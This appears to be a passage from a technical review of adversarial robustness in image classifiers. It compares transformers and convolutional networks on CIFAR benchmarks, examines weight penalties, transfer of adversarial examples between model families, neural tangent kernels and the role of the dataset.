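| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
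| | ViT-B/2 | 94.4% | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| | ViT-L/2 | 94.8% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.5% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| | ViT-B/2 | 96.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| | ViT-L/2 | 96.8% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| | ViT-B/2 | 77.9% | 42.7% | 54.9% |

The transformers had higher robust accuracy in every CIFAR-10 test, but mainly because they classified more clean images correctly. ViT-B/2 lost a slightly larger share of its correct images than the WideResNet did in all three tests. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that transformers beat WideResNets is true of robust accuracy, but these figures do not show that transformers resist perturbations better. (The shares are not a perfect comparison either, because each model starts from its own set of correct images.)

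Wu and colleagues trained the WideResNets with their usual optimiser, SGD, but used Lion for the transformers because ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with SGD. Lion does not explain the transformers' lead, since the smaller WideResNet's robust accuracy was almost the same with Lion (67.4%) as with SGD (67.3%). The training procedure can still greatly affect a comparison, because using SGD for both families would have made the transformer look far weaker.

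Wu and colleagues also chose a different $\beta$ and more label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, and apparently compared the options on the test images. With the values used for WideResNets, ViT-B/2's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.4. They give no results for repeated runs, and even without variation between runs, sampling 10,000 test images gives each robust accuracy a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The lead is therefore too small to be strong evidence that ViT-B/2 is more robust. ViT-B/2 needed 21.9 billion operations per image, compared with 38.8 billion for WRN-70-16.

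Training longer affected robust accuracy more than changing model families did. Three times as many passes through the training data raised ViT-B/2 from 71.3% to 72.5%, and five times as many raised ViT-L/2 from 72.2% to about 75.0%, with a clean accuracy of 95.8%. The longer-trained ViT-L/2 beat the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet, which had topped RobustBench in July 2024, by 1.3 points and used fewer generated images. By this result, WideResNets no longer hold the record on CIFAR-10. But of the images each model classified correctly without an attack, the WideResNet still classified a slightly larger share correctly under attack, 78.7% compared with 78.3%.

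The longest ViT-L/2 run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of machine-learning chips, assuming the reported training speed and 50,000 images per pass. Few researchers could repeat it several times to check how much the result varies, and Wu and colleagues list the computation required as a limitation.

### When overfitting does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can fit its training images perfectly under attack and still do well on new ones. This is called benign overfitting.

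Their transformer has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In each artificial image, one patch contains a signal $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, depending on the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to both signals. The attacker may change every patch by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\tau$. With $d$ values per patch and a noise level of $\sigma_p$, the signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \lVert\mu\rVert_2/(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})$. Under their conditions, adversarial training brings the training loss under attack close to zero, and the error on new images under attack is at most

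$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the limit for clean images. If the exponent for clean images is −20, the clean error is practically zero. An attacker with a budget of half the signal's norm reduces the exponent to −5, for an error of at most 0.7%, and one with 80% of the norm reduces it to −0.8, for a limit of 45%. As in the formula for linear classifiers, the budget counts against the signal that separates the classes.

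If the budget is below roughly $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's dimension, the transformer's attention learns to pick out the signal, much as in ordinary training. With a larger budget, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. Attention then stays almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which can still be robust but needs a stronger signal or more training images. At still larger budgets, the attack can overwhelm the signal and the guarantee no longer holds.

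Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet support their theory, but the CIFAR-10 transformers above are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the number of values per patch to grow faster than the square of the number of training images. With 50,000 images, that square is 2.5 billion, while a 2×2 colour patch contains 12 values. Overfitting also appeared harmful when Wu and colleagues trained on real images alone. The collapse to a linear model also seems unlikely at 8/255, since their transformers classified about 95% of clean images correctly, while Fawzi and colleagues' linear SVM mislabelled one in five images when distinguishing only airplanes from automobiles.

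### Can a weight penalty replace adversarial training?

Penalising large weights would avoid most of this extra computation if it worked as well as adversarial training. Dingeto and Kim (2024), in *Comparative Study of Adversarial Defenses*, claim that it works better for transformers and, in most cases, for convolutional networks. They trained a small convolutional network and a transformer with a penalty on both the absolute and the squared weights, and tested them with a single gradient-sign step, PGD and MIM. The table gives the average accuracy over these attacks, using the penalty strength with the highest average for each penalised model.

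| Model and training | CIFAR-10, clean | Attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 74.2% | 73.0% | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 61.2% | 76.5% | 42.8% | 42.2% |
| Convolutional, penalty | 74.7% | 73.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 83.0% | 80.1% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Transformer, adversarial | 83.4% | 81.9% | 45.7% | 51.7% |
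| Transformer, penalty | 84.0% | 82.2% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The attacks in this experiment did not work properly. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network with ordinary training and no penalty by only 1.2 points, while Mahmood and colleagues' attacks reduced every ordinarily trained network they tested to 0%. With adversarial training, the convolutional network was 15 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A working attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The true robust accuracy of this network is therefore at most 61.2%.

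Dingeto and Kim do not give a clear perturbation budget. They measure attack strength by a parameter called alpha, with values between 0.1 and 0.3 during adversarial training and up to 1.4 elsewhere. They did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, and they averaged their results over attacks, which hides the images that only one attack could break. Their adversarial training used 14,000 perturbed images. If they did not recompute these as the network changed, the defence was much weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues proposed.

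Even if the figures are accurate, they do not support the claim for convolutional networks, which did better under attack with adversarial training than with the penalty on both datasets. For transformers on CIFAR-10, the penalty did better by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the results varied erratically with the strength of the penalty. A strength of $10^{-6}$ reduced the transformer's clean accuracy from 53.9% to 34.9%, but a penalty ten times as strong gave 54.6%. One of those training runs probably went wrong, and the difference of almost 20 points is much larger than any benefit Dingeto and Kim attribute to the penalty.

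Another test used three of the MNIST digits and a single gradient-sign step at a budget of 0.2. The penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 27.8% to 66.7% and the transformer's from 66.7% to 83.3%. Each of these percentages matches a whole number of correct answers out of 18, which suggests that the test used as few as 18 images.

A weight penalty can improve robustness, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs. In a deep network, however, it can shrink the scores and their slopes together without moving the decision boundary.

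### Model family compared with training

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the four large networks trained for 2,000 passes on the same 50 million generated images (the original and modified WRN-70-16, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2) had robust accuracies within 1.5 points of each other, from 70.7% to 72.2%. The unmodified WRN-70-16 alone varied by seven points, from 63.7% to 70.7%, depending on the training method and data. Changing only the share of generated images changed ViT-B/2's robust accuracy by 17 points, although this was measured with the weaker PGD attack. The difference between ordinary and adversarial training is about 70 points. For large networks on this dataset, better training can therefore improve robustness much more than switching between a WideResNet and a transformer.

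Results on the greyscale datasets are less clear. On KMNIST at 40/255, adversarial training raised LeNet's accuracy by 24 points, but Gaussian logistic regression with ordinary training was still 45 points more accurate than the adversarially trained LeNet. If that result holds up under stronger attacks, model family matters more there than adversarial training. Nobody has trained kernel machines on millions of generated images and tested them under the full AutoAttack, so there is no comparable figure on CIFAR-10.

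Robust models have become more accurate on clean images. Schmidt and colleagues' robust WideResNet mislabelled about 13% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the best ViT-L/2 mislabels 4.2%, fewer than the 6.2% mislabelled by the ordinarily trained ResNet-164 in Mahmood and colleagues' tests. However, ViT-L/2 is far larger and had 50 million extra training images, so robust training may still reduce clean accuracy. Measuring this effect would require ordinary training of the same transformer on the same images, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

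The evidence that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy is stronger on CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained ViT-L/2 reached 82.5% clean accuracy, compared with 94.0% for Mahmood and colleagues' ordinarily trained ViT-L-16. Part of that gap may come from the data, since ViT-L-16 was first trained on about 14 million real photographs.

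## What the families share: transfer and the dataset

An adversarial example made on one classifier often fools another with a different design and different training images. This transfer suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data, not only from accidents of each classifier's training. Experiments that change the dataset but keep the network the same also suggest this.

### Transfer between unlike classifiers on MNIST

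Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five classifiers on the same 50,000 MNIST images: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training images. They attacked each one, then tested the altered images on all five and on an ensemble that took their majority vote. Most of the attacks used a single gradient-sign step with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, and the SVM attack changed the images by a similar total amount. The decision tree attack changed its images about a tenth as much.

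| Classifier tested | Share of adversarial images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 91.4% of those made on logistic regression |
| Decision tree | 87.4% of those made on logistic regression, and 47.2% to 89.3% across all sources |
| Majority vote | up to 44.1%, for those made on logistic regression |
| Convolutional network | 0.8% to 38.3% across all sources |

Logistic regression and the linear SVM both learn one weight vector per class, so it is not surprising that adversarial examples transfer from one to the other. The convolutional network may be less resistant than it looks, because the attacks were simple and the 0.8% may result from the much smaller perturbations made on the decision tree.

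Papernot and colleagues also trained five copies of each classifier on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between networks. Transfer between SVMs was weaker, and Papernot and colleagues suggest the SVM's margin may be the reason. But the SVM attack in this experiment used a strength setting of 1.5, compared with 5 in the experiment across families, so smaller perturbations could also explain the weaker transfer.

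Transfer also worked against classifiers whose type the researchers did not know. Papernot and colleagues trained logistic regression models to imitate digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.2% of the images altered to fool its imitation, and Google's mislabeled 88.9%. Amazon's turned out to be logistic regression too, while Google had not disclosed its method.

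### Gradient size and gradient direction

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for how much damage a transferred example does. Let $\hat\ell$ be the loss of the source model, on which the attacker makes the example, and $\ell$ the loss of the target. With an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the attacker moves the image by $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

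$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has $\cos\theta = 1$. If the cosine is 0.8, the transferred example raises the loss by 80% as much as a white-box attack would. The size of the target's gradient matters for both attacks, but the size of the source's gradient drops out.

They add a third factor, which is how much the source model's loss varies when the model is trained on a different sample of images. An attack on a highly variable model may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only for that model's training set.

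To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained two-class models to tell MNIST 8s from 9s. The source and target models had separate training sets of 5,900 images, and each type had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 50 units. The table gives the target's error rate at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, averaged over ten repetitions. Sources and targets with the same settings are separately trained copies.

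| Source | Linear SVM, weak | Linear SVM, strong | Gaussian SVM, weak | Gaussian SVM, strong | Network, no weight decay | Network, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 27% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 80% | 70% | 53% | 50% | 68% | 59% |
| Gaussian SVM, weak | 63% | 51% | 48% | 38% | 56% | 48% |
| Gaussian SVM, strong | 76% | 66% | 58% | 53% | 69% | 60% |
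| Network, no weight decay | 65% | 49% | 40% | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Network, weight decay | 75% | 63% | 52% | 47% | 67% | 58% |
| *White-box attack* | *100%* | *79%* | *81%* | *66%* | *90%* | *73%* |

Regularisation affected transfer more than model family did. Adversarial examples made on the weakly regularised linear SVM fooled a copy of the same SVM only 27% of the time, while those made on the strongly regularised one fooled both networks more than half the time. The difference comes from how closely the models' gradients align. The gradients of two copies of the weakly regularised SVM had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14, while those of the strongly regularised SVM and the network with weight decay had a cosine similarity of 0.79, even though these two models came from different families and shared no training images.

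Adversarial examples can transfer between models with poorly aligned gradients if the target's gradient is large. The cosine similarity between the strong and weak linear SVMs' gradients was only 0.32, yet examples made on the strong SVM fooled the weak one 80% of the time. The weak SVM was very easy to fool. A white-box attack with a budget of 1 raised its error to 96%, compared with 19% for the strong SVM.

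At that smaller budget, the Gaussian SVMs also withstood white-box attacks better than the networks. The SVMs had error rates of 10% and 17%, while the networks had about 20% with weight decay and 30% without. Both SVMs used $\gamma = 0.01$, a kernel wide enough for Han and Rubinstein's plain gradient attack to succeed on every MNIST digit they tried. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair of digits and small fully connected networks.

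Decision trees were vulnerable for a different reason. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the label. A perturbation that changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds, whichever model the attacker used to make it. This may explain why Papernot and colleagues' decision tree was so easy to fool.

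### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between the CIFAR-10 models that their white-box attacks had broken. For each pair, they attacked 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and reported the highest transfer rate among three attacks. ViT models are transformers, while BiT models and ResNets are residual convolutional networks. As before, when the source and target have the same name, they are separately trained copies.

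| Source | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R101x3 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 42.5% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 10.9% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
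| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not readily transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. This is true of most pairs, but it is doubtful that the transformers' use of attention explains it. Transfer between the BiT models and the ordinary ResNets was also low, between 7% and 23%, although both are residual convolutional networks. Examples made on transformers fooled the BiT models three times as often as they fooled the ResNets. The transformers and BiT models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before training on CIFAR-10, while the ResNets were not.

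Image size may matter as well. The pretrained models probably worked on enlarged images, and shrinking an adversarial example back to 32×32 pixels for a ResNet would average away some of the perturbation. Results on ImageNet, with much larger photographs and twice the budget, support this. Examples made on one transformer, ViT-B-16, fooled another, ViT-L-16, on 89.1% of images when both took 224-pixel images, but on only 39.6% when ViT-L-16 took 512-pixel ones.

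In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), Dongxian Wu and colleagues reported that adversarial perturbations transfer better when they are computed with more weight on the gradient through a residual network's shortcuts.

### Low transfer is not robustness

In Demontis and colleagues' formula, transfer can be low simply because the gradients point in different directions. Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors, and an image is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from each boundary. The smallest perturbation that fools one classifier leaves the other's score unchanged, so transfer is zero, although the two are equally fragile. An attacker who knows both can add the two perturbations together and fool both classifiers with an $\ell_2$ norm of only 0.71.

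Mahmood and colleagues tested a similar idea with an ensemble that picked ViT-L-16 or BiT-M-R101x3 at random for each prediction. It did well against attackers who could not see the gradients. When the attacker had all the training data and could query the ensemble, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57%, 26 points higher than a single model's. Against RayS, which uses only predicted labels, the gain was 66.5 points, though some of that may be because picking a model at random makes the labels inconsistent.

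An attack that used both models' gradients succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100. Since the ensemble chooses each model half the time, the two models' error rates on CIFAR-10 add up to about 148%, so at least 48% of the altered images fooled both. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding minimum is about 69%. Low transfer between two models makes an attack harder for someone who knows only one of them, but it does not show that either model's decision boundary is far from the images, or that few perturbations can fool both models.

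### Features that predict but break easily

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as anything computed from the image that helps predict the label. Some features remain useful after any perturbation within the budget, while others are faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ordinary training does not favor the durable ones. If the faint patterns do predict the label, different models trained on the same data will learn to use many of them. A perturbation that reverses those patterns will then fool all these models.

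Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such patterns. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a wrong label and perturbed it slightly until a trained network predicted that label. To a person, the photographs look almost unchanged and their labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on only these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

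The new network did far better than chance. In one version of the experiment, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have failed on the test images. The new network still beat chance, so it must have learned something from the perturbations about what real members of each class look like. But its accuracy was well below that of a network trained on the original images.

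In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed perturbations that fooled a network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. He also showed that a classifier can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features that predict the label, for example because it has fitted wrong labels in its training set. His results are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues. Shared features can explain the examples that transfer, but Ilyas and colleagues' experiment does not show that they explain all the others.

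In Demontis and colleagues' experiment, strong regularisation made models from different families more alike, perhaps because it suppresses patterns peculiar to individual training sets and leaves those the sets share.

### A wide network as a kernel machine

The neural tangent kernel offers a more precise link between SVMs and networks. If $f(x)$ is a network's score and $\theta$ its parameters, the kernel is

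$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Two images are similar under this kernel if changing the parameters affects their scores in similar ways. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. If such a network starts with scores of zero and trains with a square loss until it fits the data, its score becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i \, \Theta(x, x_i)$$

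where the weights $\beta_i$ depend only on the kernel and the training labels. This has the same form as an SVM's score, and the gradient that an attacker needs is $\sum_i \beta_i \nabla_x \Theta(x, x_i)$.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses this relation to compute adversarial examples from the architecture and the training data without training a network. The examples also fool finite-width networks if the network's kernel stays nearly constant during training. In this setting, the data and architecture determine much of the vulnerability before training begins.

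The paper also connects the kernel to fragile features. The matrix of kernel values between all training images has eigenvectors $u_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of scores across those images, and gradient descent fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first. These patterns tend to be the robust features, and the paper finds them consistent across architectures.

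The norm of a kernel machine that fits the labels $y$ exactly suggests why patterns with small eigenvalues are fragile:

$$\lVert f \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{(u_k \cdot y)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A larger norm gives a weaker guarantee on the distance to the decision boundary. Fitting a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds 100 times as much to the squared norm as fitting an equally strong pattern with an eigenvalue of 1. Stopping training early leaves patterns with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, which might make the classifier more robust and less accurate.

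This account is less reliable for ordinary networks, whose kernels change as they learn features. Yadav and colleagues found that Laplacian kernel machines became less robust when they learned features, so a fixed kernel may leave out part of what makes networks vulnerable.

### The same networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Changing the dataset while keeping the network fixed gives more direct evidence about the role of the data. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained LeNet, ResNet50 and a fully connected network on both datasets. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels, so each network had the same number of inputs and parameters on both. They trained 20 copies per dataset from the same 20 sets of starting weights.

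They attacked with a single gradient-sign step at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.3. If $a(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy at budget $\epsilon$, their robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3 \, a(0)} \int_0^{0.3} a(\epsilon) \, d\epsilon$$

This is the average accuracy over the range of budgets, as a share of clean accuracy. It is 1 if the attack has no effect.

| Network | $R$ on MNIST | $R$ on CIFAR-10 |
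|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Every network scored four to nine times higher on MNIST. A one-step attack overstates robustness, but the difference between datasets also appears under stronger attacks. Under PGD at 8/255, Yadav and colleagues' LeNet kept 96.4% accuracy on QMNIST, the rebuilt version of MNIST, while Mahmood and colleagues' ordinary ResNets lost all of their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

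The ranking of the three architectures is less certain. ResNet50's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.076 to 0.139 in the last 25 passes through the training data. It may have risen either because the decision boundary moved away from the images or because the network's outputs became so extreme that the one-step attack no longer had a useful gradient.

Kunhardt and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. ResNet50 scored 0.30 on digits and 0.08 on objects, and the fully connected network scored 0.15 and 0.02. Both tasks used the same kind of image, so the difference must come from what the networks had to recognise.

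The networks were less robust to attacks on blended digits than on ordinary MNIST, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to the more complex images. But blending also halves the contrast of the digit, so an attacker needs only half the perturbation to cancel it. If accuracy on ordinary MNIST is close to zero beyond a budget of 0.3, this would cut $R$ roughly in half. $R$ did fall by about half, from 0.57 to 0.30 for ResNet50 and from 0.31 to 0.15 for the fully connected network. The photograph in the background may therefore have contributed little to the drop.

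Pretraining on the other dataset made little difference to LeNet. Its score fell from 0.52 to 0.50 on MNIST and rose from 0.10 to 0.11 on CIFAR-10. The final training dataset mattered far more.

Kunhardt and colleagues suggest that networks trained on MNIST are more robust because the digits occupy fewer dimensions of pixel space, but they did not test this. The distance between classes may also matter. Fawzi and colleagues measured the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class, and found it was almost twice as large for a pair of digits as for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

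### Does the number of pixels matter?

In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that larger inputs make networks more vulnerable, largely regardless of architecture. Researchers usually choose a network's random starting weights so that its scores have about the same size whatever the number of inputs $d$. The score's gradient then has entries of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and their absolute values add up to about

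$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert_1 \approx d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can therefore change the score by about $28\epsilon$ with MNIST's 784 inputs and $55\epsilon$ with CIFAR-10's 3,072. The researchers proved that this change grows with the number of inputs for many standard architectures at the start of training. In experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, although stronger regularisation weakened it.

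The number of inputs cannot explain Kunhardt and colleagues' result, because they made it the same for both datasets. It also cannot explain why Yadav and colleagues' LeNet was so much more robust on QMNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, since the images in both have 784 pixels. Even between ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula predicts only a twofold difference.

Other experiments suggest that vulnerability may not always increase with input size. Fooling Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM took about the same change per pixel on enlarged digits as on the originals, and Galloway and colleagues eliminated this relationship by replacing batch normalisation with weight decay.

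A linear classifier shows how weight decay could remove the link. Suppose each pixel of an image is replaced by $k$ identical copies. The classifier can keep the same score by splitting the pixel's weight $v$ into $k$ weights of $v/k$. The sum of absolute weights then stays the same, and so does the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary. Random starting weights are not split evenly, but weight decay favours an even split because it reduces the pixel's contribution to the squared-weight penalty from $v^2$ to $v^2/k$.
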